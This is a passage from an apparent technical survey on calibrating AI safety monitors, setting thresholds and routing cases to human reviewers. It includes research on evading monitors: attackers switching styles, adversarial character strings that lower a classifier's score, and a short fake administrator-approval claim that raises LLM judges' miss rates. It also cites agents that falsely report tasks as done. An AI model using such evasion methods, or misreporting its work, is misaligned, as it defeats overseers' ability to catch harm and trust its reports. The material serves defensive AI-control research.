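The method suits a monitor that is too extreme by the same factor everywhere. It can't repair one that is overconfident about documents but accurate about prompts, and a T fitted to old attacks may be wrong for new ones. Because the method keeps the scores in the same order, a threshold of 0.01 on the repaired scores is equivalent to one of about 0.00002 on the original scores.

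If only the base rate has changed, from b to b′, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

When the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, a score of 0.02 becomes about 0.17, and a score of 0.001 becomes 0.01. An overseer with a threshold of 0.01 should now block everything that the monitor originally scored above 0.001.

Elkan's proof assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless cases has changed. The overseer must also know the new base rate, and an estimate based on the share of cases flagged can be badly wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless cases. If it flags 1.89% of all cases, the estimated base rate is 1%. Now suppose attacks rise to 5% of cases, but in a new form that the monitor catches only 10% of the time. It then flags 1.45% of all cases, and the same calculation gives 0.5%. The overseer would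 lower all the scores even though attacks had become five times as common.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods can guarantee a limit on error rates without treating scores as probabilities. To limit misses, the overseer can score n harmful cases that weren't used to train the monitor and set the threshold at the lowest score. If the next harmful case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold and is missed is at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 cases, this limit is 5%. With 99 cases, the overseer can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and keep the same limit.

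*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) sets out this ranking argument in general form. The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the probabilities. Attackers who change their methods break that condition.

The guarantee can be useless even when the condition holds. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested 23 language models as judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attack goals, using half of the data to set each threshold. With a target of 5% missed attacks, every judge blocked everything. This follows from the arithmetic above, because half of the 35 attack goals is at most 18, one fewer than the 19 needed. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions.

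A limit on misses per action is weaker than it seems, because an attacker can try many times. Ray's simplest remedy is to divide the limit by the number of steps. A 5% limit over 20 steps then becomes 0.25% per step, and guaranteeing that rate takes at least 399 harmful examples.

The guarantee is also an average over all harmful cases. A monitor can meet a 5% limit on missed cases while missing half of one kind of attack that makes up a tenth of the total. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for every kind of input without assumptions about the data.

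When new inputs differ from old ones, an overseer can give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. According to Gibbs and Candès, this requires that the relation between an input and its true label stay the same and that the overseer know accurately how much more common each kind of input has become. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried to estimate those weights for four safety classifiers. For three of them, the method failed without warning because the program comparing old and new inputs separated them perfectly. Every calibration case therefore got the minimum weight, and the weighting had no effect.

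Simplifying the data first helped on the one shift where Leong checked it. With Llama Guard, the share of cases in which the guarantee held rose by 33 percentage points. But the calibration cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test also violated the first condition. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes an attack through social pressure that leaves the input unchanged, so every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect.

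An operator can notice some failures without knowing any true labels. A conformal classifier returns the set of labels it can't rule out. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, moved classifiers of network traffic from one dataset to another, and the true label fell outside the returned set every time, even where the model's top answer was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which an operator could notice. A confident miss is not visible in this way, because its set contains the single label "harmless".

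An overseer can also leave a safety margin. If an attacker's rewording can raise the miss rate by at most η, calibrating the threshold to the target miss rate minus η restores the guarantee. This requires proof of the bound η, which must be smaller than the target. Ray added one 16-token claim of administrator approval to the attacks, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in that test. Ray measured this only at a threshold of 0.5, but margins of that size would make a 5% target impossible.

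### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

An overseer who learns the true outcome after each case can keep correcting the scores, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that this requires randomness. An adversary can defeat any fixed forecasting rule by making the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and preventing it otherwise. A forecaster can still become calibrated by drawing each forecast partly at random, because the adversary must choose the outcome without seeing the draw. According to *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020), the total error over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the upper limit on the error per case shrinks tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

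The forecaster needs no knowledge of what is being forecast, so calibration of this kind doesn't make a monitor any better at recognising attacks.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recalibrate a monitor while keeping the information in its scores. A simple version keeps a running record for each score. If 10 of the 200 cases that the monitor scored 0.001 turned out to be harmful, it replaces the next 0.001 with 0.05. Over time, the recalibrated scores' losses approach those of the original scores with the calibration error removed. This method can't separate the 10 harmful cases from the 190 harmless ones, though, because they all had the same score. With F = 1 and M = 99, the overseer would now block every case the monitor scores 0.001.

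Gibbs and Candès adjust the threshold instead of the scores. Their method tracks a setting a, and a lower value makes the system more cautious. After each case:

new a = old a + γ × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 if the system was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, each error lowers a by 0.0045 and each correct result raises it by 0.0005. Whatever the data, the total number of errors stays within 181 of 10% of the number of cases. After 18,100 cases, the error rate is therefore within one percentage point of 10%.

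To control misses, the overseer would have to count only harmful cases. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 18,100 harmful cases would take 181 million actions. Counting all cases would be quicker but would reveal little about misses, since a monitor that missed every attack would still be right 99.99% of the time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also notes that the guarantee holds only on average over the stream. An attacker could send obvious attacks until the threshold relaxed and then switch to subtle ones.

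All these methods need true outcomes, which an overseer often never learns. A blocked command has no consequences to observe, and a harmful command that the monitor missed may go unnoticed. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) reduces the information needed, and its guarantee holds even against an attacker who reacts to earlier decisions. The method needs the true label only when its prediction set contains it, but it still needs to know whether each prediction was wrong. With only two labels, such as safe and harmful, the overseer must therefore still learn of every miss.

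In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) present a method for setting thresholds that needs no feedback on automatic decisions. It obtains the true labels for a small random share of cases and uses them to estimate how every possible threshold would have performed. They also prove that choosing which cases to label, instead of picking them at random, can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

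One test of the method used 6,404 prompts rewritten to get past a safety classifier, which had to sort them into 14 categories (one safe and 13 kinds of risk). The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on these. With labels for about 5% of the prompts and 64 possible thresholds, the method produced sets of about three categories each, and 72% of the sets contained the right category. The proven minimum at this sample size is only about 48%. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the system's decisions, such as someone who probes a monitor and changes tactics.

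### Attacks ranked below harmless cases

Temperature scaling and the base-rate correction can't correct the ranking when an attack scores lower than a harmless case. Suppose an attack scores 0.002 and a harmless document scores 0.01. Any rescaling that preserves the order of scores leaves the attack below the document, so every threshold that catches the attack also flags the document.

Lowering the threshold then mostly adds false alarms. In this invented example, a monitor reviews 1,000,000 cases, 100 of them harmful:

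| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 1,000 | – |
| 0.01 | 70 | 10,000 | 900 |
| 0.001 | 75 | 100,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.0001 | 95 | 800,000 | 35,000 |

If a false alarm has a loss of F = 1 and a miss has a loss of M = 99, the loss formula gives a threshold of 0.01. The formula assumes that scores are true probabilities, and these are not. The total loss is 12,970 at a threshold of 0.01, 4,960 at 0.5, and 9,900 with the monitor switched off, so using the formula here would be worse than having no monitor. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 is worthwhile only if one miss is at least as bad as 900 false alarms.

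A correction can help if it changes the order of the scores. For example, a correction based on the running record for each score can rank a low score where attacks were common above a higher score where they were rare. But Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that the information a rule uses limits how well it can perform. For any given miss rate, no combination or reprocessing of that information can reduce the false-alarm rate below a certain minimum.

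Doing better requires new information. Ray gave judges pairs of tool calls with identical text. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from an untrusted tool's output. A judge that saw only the text could do no better than chance. When told the source, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 56% of pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97%.

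### When the attacker chooses the attack

A catch rate measured on past attacks is an average over the styles that attackers used. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks in style A and 10% of those in style B. If 90% of attacks use style A and the rest use B, the overall catch rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%. If all the attackers then switch to B, the catch rate falls to 10%, even though the monitor and its threshold haven't changed.

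The overseer can prepare for this. Perhaps style A arrives in prompts and style B in documents. Raising the threshold for prompts and lowering it for documents could keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% while changing the catch rates to 70% and 60%. The table compares this retuned monitor with other options, again with invented figures:

| Option | Style A caught | Style B caught | Caught in the 90/10 mix | Caught in the worst case | False-alarm rate |
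|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 10% | 1% |
| Retuned monitor | 70% | 60% | 69% | 60% | 1% |
| Second monitor alone | 20% | 80% | 26% | 20% | 1% |
| Random choice between original and second | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% | 1% |
| Original and second together, either can flag | at least 95% | at least 80% | at least 93.5% | at least 80% | 1% to 2% |

The original monitor does better on average, but if the overseer has no second monitor, the retuned one does better in the worst case. The retuned monitor's catch rate is 17.5 percentage points lower on the current mix of attacks, but it becomes the better choice once more than a third of attacks use style B. An overseer should expect that shift if attackers learn from failure. However, the worst case covers only known styles, and an attacker may find a new one.

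Attackers also care whether an attack works after it gets past the monitor. If style B worked half as often as style A at that stage, an attack in style B would have a 45% chance of success against the original monitor, compared with at most 5% for style A. Attackers would lose their reason to switch only if style B were more than 18 times less effective than style A after getting through.

Randomising helps when two options have opposite weaknesses. In the table, the overseer randomly assigns 41% of cases to the original monitor and the rest to the second, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one style over the other. This guarantees a catch rate of 51%, compared with 20% for the better monitor alone. The attacker must not know which monitor will check a case, and repeated attempts undo most of the benefit. If the monitor is chosen afresh each time, an attacker who makes three attempts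 has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

If overseers draw the threshold at random, say between 0.3 and 0.7, an attacker can no longer rely on a score of 0.49 getting through. But an attack that scores 0.001 still passes every time, so a random threshold doesn't help against attacks that the monitor confidently rates as safe.

Running both monitors on every case gives the best result in the table, but it takes more computing and can raise up to twice as many false alarms. The benefit depends on whether the monitors miss different attacks. If each misses 20% of attacks independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second catches nothing new. Using different models doesn't guarantee different misses. In Li's two-stage system, the stages tended to make errors on the same cases because some cases were hard for both, whether or not the same model ran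 both stages.

Leong tested second monitors on 49 attacks that had fooled a classifier called DeBERTa. Each attack contained a string of characters that a search program had chosen to lower DeBERTa's score. Llama Guard, which has a different design, flagged 37, and Text-Moderation, which has the same basic design as DeBERTa, flagged 46. In another experiment, the attacker had full access to two related classifiers and got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. The second monitor was much less useful once the attacker was trying to fool it too.

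A second monitor must also return a score. Leong limited three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 16 tokens each, and none gave a valid score in 100 attempts. They used all their tokens on hidden reasoning, so the software recorded a default score. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure.

Blocking can also change what an AI agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a monitor based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The monitor stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running. An overseer who chose a threshold from records of unmonitored agents would not have accounted for those 22.

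### A floor under very low scores

An overseer can set a floor for scores and treat any lower score as equal to it. With a floor of 0.002, for example, a score of 0.000001 counts as 0.002. The overseer should base the floor on evidence. Elkan describes a standard way to smooth extreme estimates, which is to use (k + 1)/(n + 2) instead of k/n when k of n cases were harmful. If reviewers checked 498 low-scoring cases and found no harm, this gives 1/500, or 0.002. To justify a floor of 0.0001, they would have to check 9,998 cases and find no harm.

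When every miss costs the same, a floor below the threshold changes no decisions, and a floor above it blocks everything. The floor becomes useful when costs vary. With F = 1 and a floor of 0.002, the cost rule blocks any action for which a miss would cost more than 499, whatever its score. The overseer could escalate these actions instead of blocking them. An agent could then still list files on a low score, but it would need a second check to delete shared branches.

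A floor also stops one confident mistake from outweighing another monitor's warning. Suppose one monitor scores an attack 0.000001, another scores it 0.9, and the overseer averages their log-odds. The combined score is 0.003, below the 0.01 threshold. Raising the lower score to a floor of 0.01 before averaging gives a combined score of 0.23, so the overseer blocks the attack.

The floor can become too low if attackers find a new style of attack that the monitor scores near 0. The overseer then needs new labels for low-scoring cases and can get them from random audits.

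## Theory and simulation of sending cases to human reviewers

Besides allowing or blocking a case, an overseer can escalate it and pay for a person's time. Let R be the cost of one review, in the same units as the false-alarm cost F and the miss cost M, and assume for now that the reviewer never makes mistakes. For a case with probability of harm p, Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, is to escalate whenever R is less than both the average cost of allowing the case, p·M, and that of blocking it, (1 − p)·F:

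escalate when R / M < p < 1 − R / F

With F = 1, M = 99 and R = 0.1, the overseer allows cases below 0.001, blocks cases above 0.9 and escalates everything in between. If R rises to 0.99 while F and M stay the same, the middle band disappears and the overseer has no reason to escalate any case.

The simplest version assigns a loss of 1 to either kind of error and a loss of c to a review, so the review band runs from c to 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, cases with p = 0.88 and p = 0.96 are treated the same because both are above 0.8. An error in the score matters only when it moves a case across a boundary, for example by letting a case through unread when a review would have had a lower expected loss.

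*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and escalations when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Some methods also limit reviewers' workload, such as one in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that minimises total cost while keeping the share of escalated cases below a set value. An overseer fits these thresholds to labelled cases, so they can fail when attacks change, as any fixed threshold can.

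*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the cost of review to differ from case to case. A reviewer may need ten seconds for a short command and twenty minutes for the log of a long session. If R is 0.8 for such logs, their band runs only from 0.008 to 0.2.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers approve some harmful cases and block some harmless ones. If they approve a share m of harmful cases and block a share f of harmless ones, escalating a case costs:

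R + p·m·M + (1 − p)·f·F

Suppose reviewers approve 20% of harmful cases and block 5% of harmless ones. With the same costs as before, escalating has the lowest expected cost only when the probability of harm, p, is between about 0.002 and 0.04, compared with 0.001 to 0.9 when reviewers make no errors. At p = 0.05, blocking has an expected cost of 0.95 and escalating 1.14, because reviewers would approve some harmful cases. When misses are very costly, an overseer with fallible reviewers should block many cases that Chow's rule would escalate.

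Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term *learning to defer* in *Predict Responsibly* for methods that take the reviewer's errors into account during training. Their training objective counts the model's error when the model decides and the person's error when the model passes the case on. They prove that this reduces to the older approach when the person's expected error is the same for every case. In their example, a model has low confidence on melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse at recognising them, so the model should decide anyway.

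*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains the classifier and the deferral rule from samples of the expert's decisions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Overconfidence distorts this comparison too. Suppose reviewers judge 85% of some group of cases correctly, while the monitor is 99% confident but right only 60% of the time. A deferral rule that relies on the monitor's confidence would send none of these cases to reviewers. Training on past decisions doesn't prevent this when an attack is new, because the training data contain no examples of it.

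### Confident misses and the middle band

The most common way to escalate is to pick out middling scores. Here is an invented set of 100 attacks, with a band from 0.05 to 0.95:

| Safety score | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 60 | The system blocks them |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 5 | A reviewer sees them |
| Below 0.05 | 35 | The system allows them unread |

The automatic rule leaves 40 attacks unblocked, and reviewers see only 5 of them. Perfect reviewers would therefore raise the number of attacks stopped from 60 to 65. Hiring more reviewers or giving them more time per case would not raise it further.

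The figures are invented, but some monitors do score like this. Every attack that the three monitors missed in Biswas's study scored below 0.03, so a band starting at 0.05 would have caught none of them. Lan and colleagues report average scores for missed attacks, meaning those that scored below 0.5. The larger Prompt Guard's missed attacks averaged 0.011, so at most 22% of them can have scored 0.05 or more. The average for Jev, the model trained to give calibrated probabilities, was 0.163, so at least a quarter of its missed attacks must have scored 0.05 or more, which makes a middle band more useful with a monitor like Jev.

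A classifier can hand a case to a human reviewer for two reasons, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A case is ambiguous if similar cases in the training data had different labels. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a case is novel if the training data contained few or no similar cases. Sending cases with middling scores to reviewers is meant to catch the ambiguous ones. It can miss a new kind of attack, which is novel, because a classifier may not give unfamiliar input a middling score.

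Overseers can also escalate every case that looks unfamiliar, but this can overload reviewers with cases the monitor handles well, as the jailbreaks in Biswas's tests would have done.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how well referring low-confidence cases works when image quality drops. They trained classifiers of satellite and aerial images on top of 16 existing networks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severity grades. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under grade 3 cloud and 15% under grade 5, and almost all the classifiers became overconfident. On clean images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. That gain shrank to about zero as image quality worsened, and for a few networks, setting cases aside slightly lowered accuracy.

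Part of this decline is arithmetic. When 84% of answers are right, removing 10% of the cases, all of them wrong, raises accuracy to 93%. When only 15% are right, the same removal raises it to 16.7% at best. Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far the confidence ranking fell short of a perfect one across all possible referral rates, where 0 is perfect. The score rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under grade 3 cloud and 0.201 under grade 5. At those accuracies, a random ranking would score roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. Confidence therefore still carried some information under grade 5 cloud, but its score was about 70% of the random score, up from about a quarter on clean images.

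Temperature scaling fitted to clean images didn't help. For the networks trained on satellite and aerial images, the calibration error under grade 3 cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. All the image damage was synthetic, and none of it was chosen to fool the classifiers. The study is good evidence that referring low-confidence cases to human reviewers can fail under distribution shift, but it doesn't measure how badly this fails against attackers.

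Any referral rule also needs a comparison with random referral at the same rate, because referring cases always leaves the automatic system with fewer errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes this comparison for a monitor that stops an agent after repeated tool errors or when its answer contains a number that appears in none of its data. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks ending in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut that share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right cases.

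Reviewers can still improve decisions on the cases a monitor does flag. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale et al., 2025) found that referring only flagged cases to people raised detection by about 15% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Escalating by stakes, by disagreement or at random

An overseer can choose cases for review by something other than the monitor's score. Suppose the 100 attacks above come among 1,000,000 actions and the overseer can pay for about 2,000 reviews. The table gives the number of unblocked attacks, out of 40, that would reach a reviewer under invented assumptions:

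| Cases sent to reviewers | Reviews | Unblocked attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0.05 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Actions that nobody can undo | 2,000 | 20 |
| Cases that a second monitor flags and the first doesn't | 2,000 | 12 |
| A random sample of all actions | 2,000 | 0.08 on average |

The figure of 20 is based on the assumption that half of these attacks involve an irreversible action. The figure of 12 is based on the assumption that the second monitor flags 30% of them, along with 0.2% of harmless actions. The random sample's result needs no such assumption because it is 0.2% of 40, or 0.08.

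**Stakes.** Under Chow's rule, the lower boundary is R / M, so it falls as M, the loss from a miss, rises. With R = 0.1 and scores that never fall below 0.002, escalating has a lower expected loss than allowing whenever M exceeds 50, however low the monitor's score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

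Someone has to decide in advance which actions count as high-stakes, and the list may be wrong. Deleting shared branches obviously belongs on it. Posting a private script to a public site is easier to overlook because the agent can delete the post, even though people may already have read the script. The rule also lets through harm that builds up over many small steps.

Overseers can send a case to a human reviewer when two monitors disagree about it, since at least one of them is wrong and the reviewer can find out which. This can expose an attack that one monitor confidently missed, because the second monitor doesn't depend on the first one's score. It fails when both monitors miss the same attack. Lehmann and colleagues tried averaging five classifiers that differed only in their random starting values and training order. This partly reduced the calibration error under grade 3 cloud, but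 for one network, Prithvi, it increased the error under grade 5. Monitors that work in different ways are more likely to disagree when one of them misses an attack.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example from agents that report a task as done when it isn't. Language models acting as judges were poor at spotting these false reports, with a best AUROC of 0.65 on customer-service tasks and 0.54 on tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. They tended to treat a confident closing message or a long series of actions as a sign of success. Simple classifiers based on word or command frequencies reached 0.83 and 0.95 on the same two sets of tasks. When each method could send the same number of cases to human reviewers, the simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false reports as the best judge.

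A simple monitor of a different kind can therefore help reviewers more than a more sophisticated one. But Advani trained the simple classifiers on labelled examples from the same benchmarks, and the agents weren't trying to evade them. The classifiers might lose their advantage against a new kind of attack.

In a **random audit**, reviewers examine cases drawn at random, whatever their score. The table shows that this hardly ever stops an attack, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how much harm is getting through and can reveal a kind of attack that no monitor or list of dangerous actions covers.

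### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose reviewers check n randomly drawn cases that the system allowed, and find nothing harmful. If a share h of all allowed cases were harmful, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − h)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n

For 10,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.03%. This sounds reassuring, but 0.03% of a million is 300 harmful actions.

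In the example, the monitor blocks 60 of 100 attacks and lets 40 through. An audit of 10,000 allowed actions would find no attacks 67% of the time. If the monitor let all 100 attacks through, the audit would still find none 37% of the time. Finding none is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor works at all.

To show a tighter limit, such as at most 10 harmful actions in a million, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 cases and find none harmful. At Erbacher's pace of twelve cases an hour, this would take 25,000 hours, compared with about 830 hours for the audit of 10,000 cases.

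The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they review. If they recognise only 80% of them, the limit from a clean audit of 10,000 actions rises from 300 to 375 harmful actions in a million. Even with perfect reviewers, finding a single harmful action raises the limit to about 470 in a million. The limit applies only to the period audited, so a clean result from last month does not limit how much harm an attack that began this week could be causing.

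This upper limit is the more cautious choice for an overseer who uses the audit to set a floor under low scores. After 10,000 clean cases, it is three times the floor from Elkan's smoothed estimate.

Overseers learn more from audits that concentrate on a small group of dangerous actions. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are irreversible, and reviewers check a random half of them. If five were harmful, the audit would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so a clean result makes it unlikely that there are five or more. The same 10,000 reviews spread randomly across all million actions would only make it unlikely that there are 300 or more. The overseer still needs to randomly sample the other 980,000 actions at a lower rate, because the concentrated audit doesn't cover them.

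### When the queue grows

All these methods compete for the same reviewers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that reviewers' time in large organisations was scarce before agents began proposing code changes.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, judges how risky it looks, and checks it fully only if the risk justifies the time. A full check also delays everything waiting behind it, so when the queue is long, the reviewer reserves full checks for riskier drafts. The reviewer fully checks more drafts when errors do more harm or when checking is more effective.

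In Chow's rule, a longer review queue means a higher R. If R rises from 0.1 to 0.5, with F = 1 and M = 99, the band of scores sent to reviewers shrinks from 0.001–0.9 to 0.005–0.5. The overseer then allows cases scored between 0.001 and 0.005 without review. If the monitor is overconfident, these will include some harmful cases that it confidently scored as safe.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that a review load that grows by a fixed percentage each period eventually exceeds a capacity that grows by a fixed amount. Suppose a company has 1,000 cases a day to review, growing by 5% a month, and can review 2,000 a day, growing by 100 a month. The load exceeds capacity in month 35. Doubling the starting capacity to 4,000 a day postpones this only to month 44. Keeping the original capacity but halving the load's growth rate to 2.5% a month postpones it to month 101. An overseer therefore gains more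 from slowing the growth in escalations than from a single round of hiring.

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can also target the referral step or the reviewers' workload.

### Reviewers who tire

The calculations so far give reviewers the same error rate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption in a system called FALCON. They suppose that a reviewer warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases reviewed so far in a session, accuracy up to a peak at case a is:

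accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / a)²

After the peak it is:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − b)))

Here b is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. In one of the paper's example settings, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a base of 70%. In a session of 200 cases, it peaks at case 10 and is still 98% at case 50, then falls to 85% at case 75 and 72% at case 100. Nearly all the loss comes between cases 50 and 100, so an overseer who checked on the reviewer early in the session would see no sign of it.

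FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to escalate. It bases each decision on the case and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled, and it keeps total escalations within set limits. Early in the session, it sends easy cases to the classifier to save the reviewer for harder ones. Late in the session, it may send even a hard case to the classifier because the reviewer has become less reliable.

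Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image collections, including photographs of objects and slides of colon tissue. FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all possible shares of cases sent to reviewers, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competitor's. On the object photographs, after every method had trained on the same pattern of fatigue, FALCON's advantage was 5 points when reviewers tired quickly and 0.8 points when they stayed accurate.

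The experiments used simulated reviewers that followed an assumed fatigue curve. They show that a system can exploit such a curve if it exists, but not that real reviewers follow one. In one test the curve came from real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but the answers were still simulated. The simulated reviewers also made mistakes at random, whereas real reviewers probably make more of them on cases designed to look harmless.

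*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied the idea to coding agents. Turan wrote 125 proposed actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to block. The last two groups, 83 actions in total, counted as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and Anthropic's model Claude Haiku scored the rest. The system escalated every action scoring at or above a threshold and allowed the others.

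The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a capacity C and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − C))

At a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the system allowed them or because the reviewer approved them:

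| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating every action let more danger through than escalating about two thirds of them. This is because, in the formula, each review past the reviewer's capacity makes all later ones less reliable until they reach the minimum. If ten dangerous actions are still to come during the decline, one more escalation reduces the expected number of catches by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If the reviewer is 80% reliable at that point, escalating an action is worthwhile only if it has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous.

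Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about people. The percentages depend heavily on the test set. With 83 dangerous actions and a capacity of 25, even a system that escalated exactly those 83 would let about 37% of them through, so the 42% in the table is close to the best possible. The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, the formula would give about 51% for escalating everything, not 57%.

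Under the same formula, escalating everything does even worse when harm is rare. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous and placed at random, the reviewer would approve the dangerous action about 76% of the time. A monitor that escalated only 25 actions, with a 70% chance of including the dangerous one, would let it through 30% of the time. This advantage disappears if the monitor confidently scores the dangerous action as safe, because it then never escalates that action.

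Turan's count also depends on one person's view of what is dangerous. Three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers, labelled the same actions, and their labels agreed only moderately. The cautious persona labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe.

### Following a reviewer's accuracy over time

A reviewer's accuracy may rise with practice, recover after lunch or fall with fatigue in a way that no standard curve describes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) therefore gives the deferral rule a record of whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. The rule escalates a case when the reviewer is currently at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

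They tested this on object photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time. When they replayed each annotator's 200 actual answers in the original order, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The replay is stronger evidence than a wholly simulated reviewer, because real annotators make more mistakes on harder pictures.

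The method also helped on chest X-rays and abusive posts, though the reviewers were simulated. On the X-rays, average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the reviewers' decline to make differences between the methods easier to see. On the posts, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Most of the benefit came from learning how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all information about the reviewer's recent answers made results on the photographs at most 0.36 points worse. That information became more valuable when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, such as when accuracy suddenly dropped. The method assumes that only the reviewer changes, not the cases, so it offers no protection when attacks change too.

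The system also needs data on which of the reviewer's answers were right, and it can get this only from cases it escalated. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has nearly stopped escalating can't detect that the reviewer has recovered. They suggest escalating an occasional case to check.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measuring reviewers' catch rate by planting known-bad actions in the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their usual workload. If they catch 40 out of 50, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. The overseer can put that figure into the cost formula for fallible reviewers and repeat the test at different times of day to measure fatigue. The estimate will be too high if the planted actions are easier to recognise than real attacks.

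## Experiments on how people use a stated confidence

In most of the simulations above, a reviewer's error rate didn't depend on what the monitor reported. Real reviewers often see a score or an alarm before they decide, and it can change their decision. Most experiments on this come from outside AI safety and use aids that identify photographs or sound alarms in a simulated factory.

### A photo task with a miscalibrated aid

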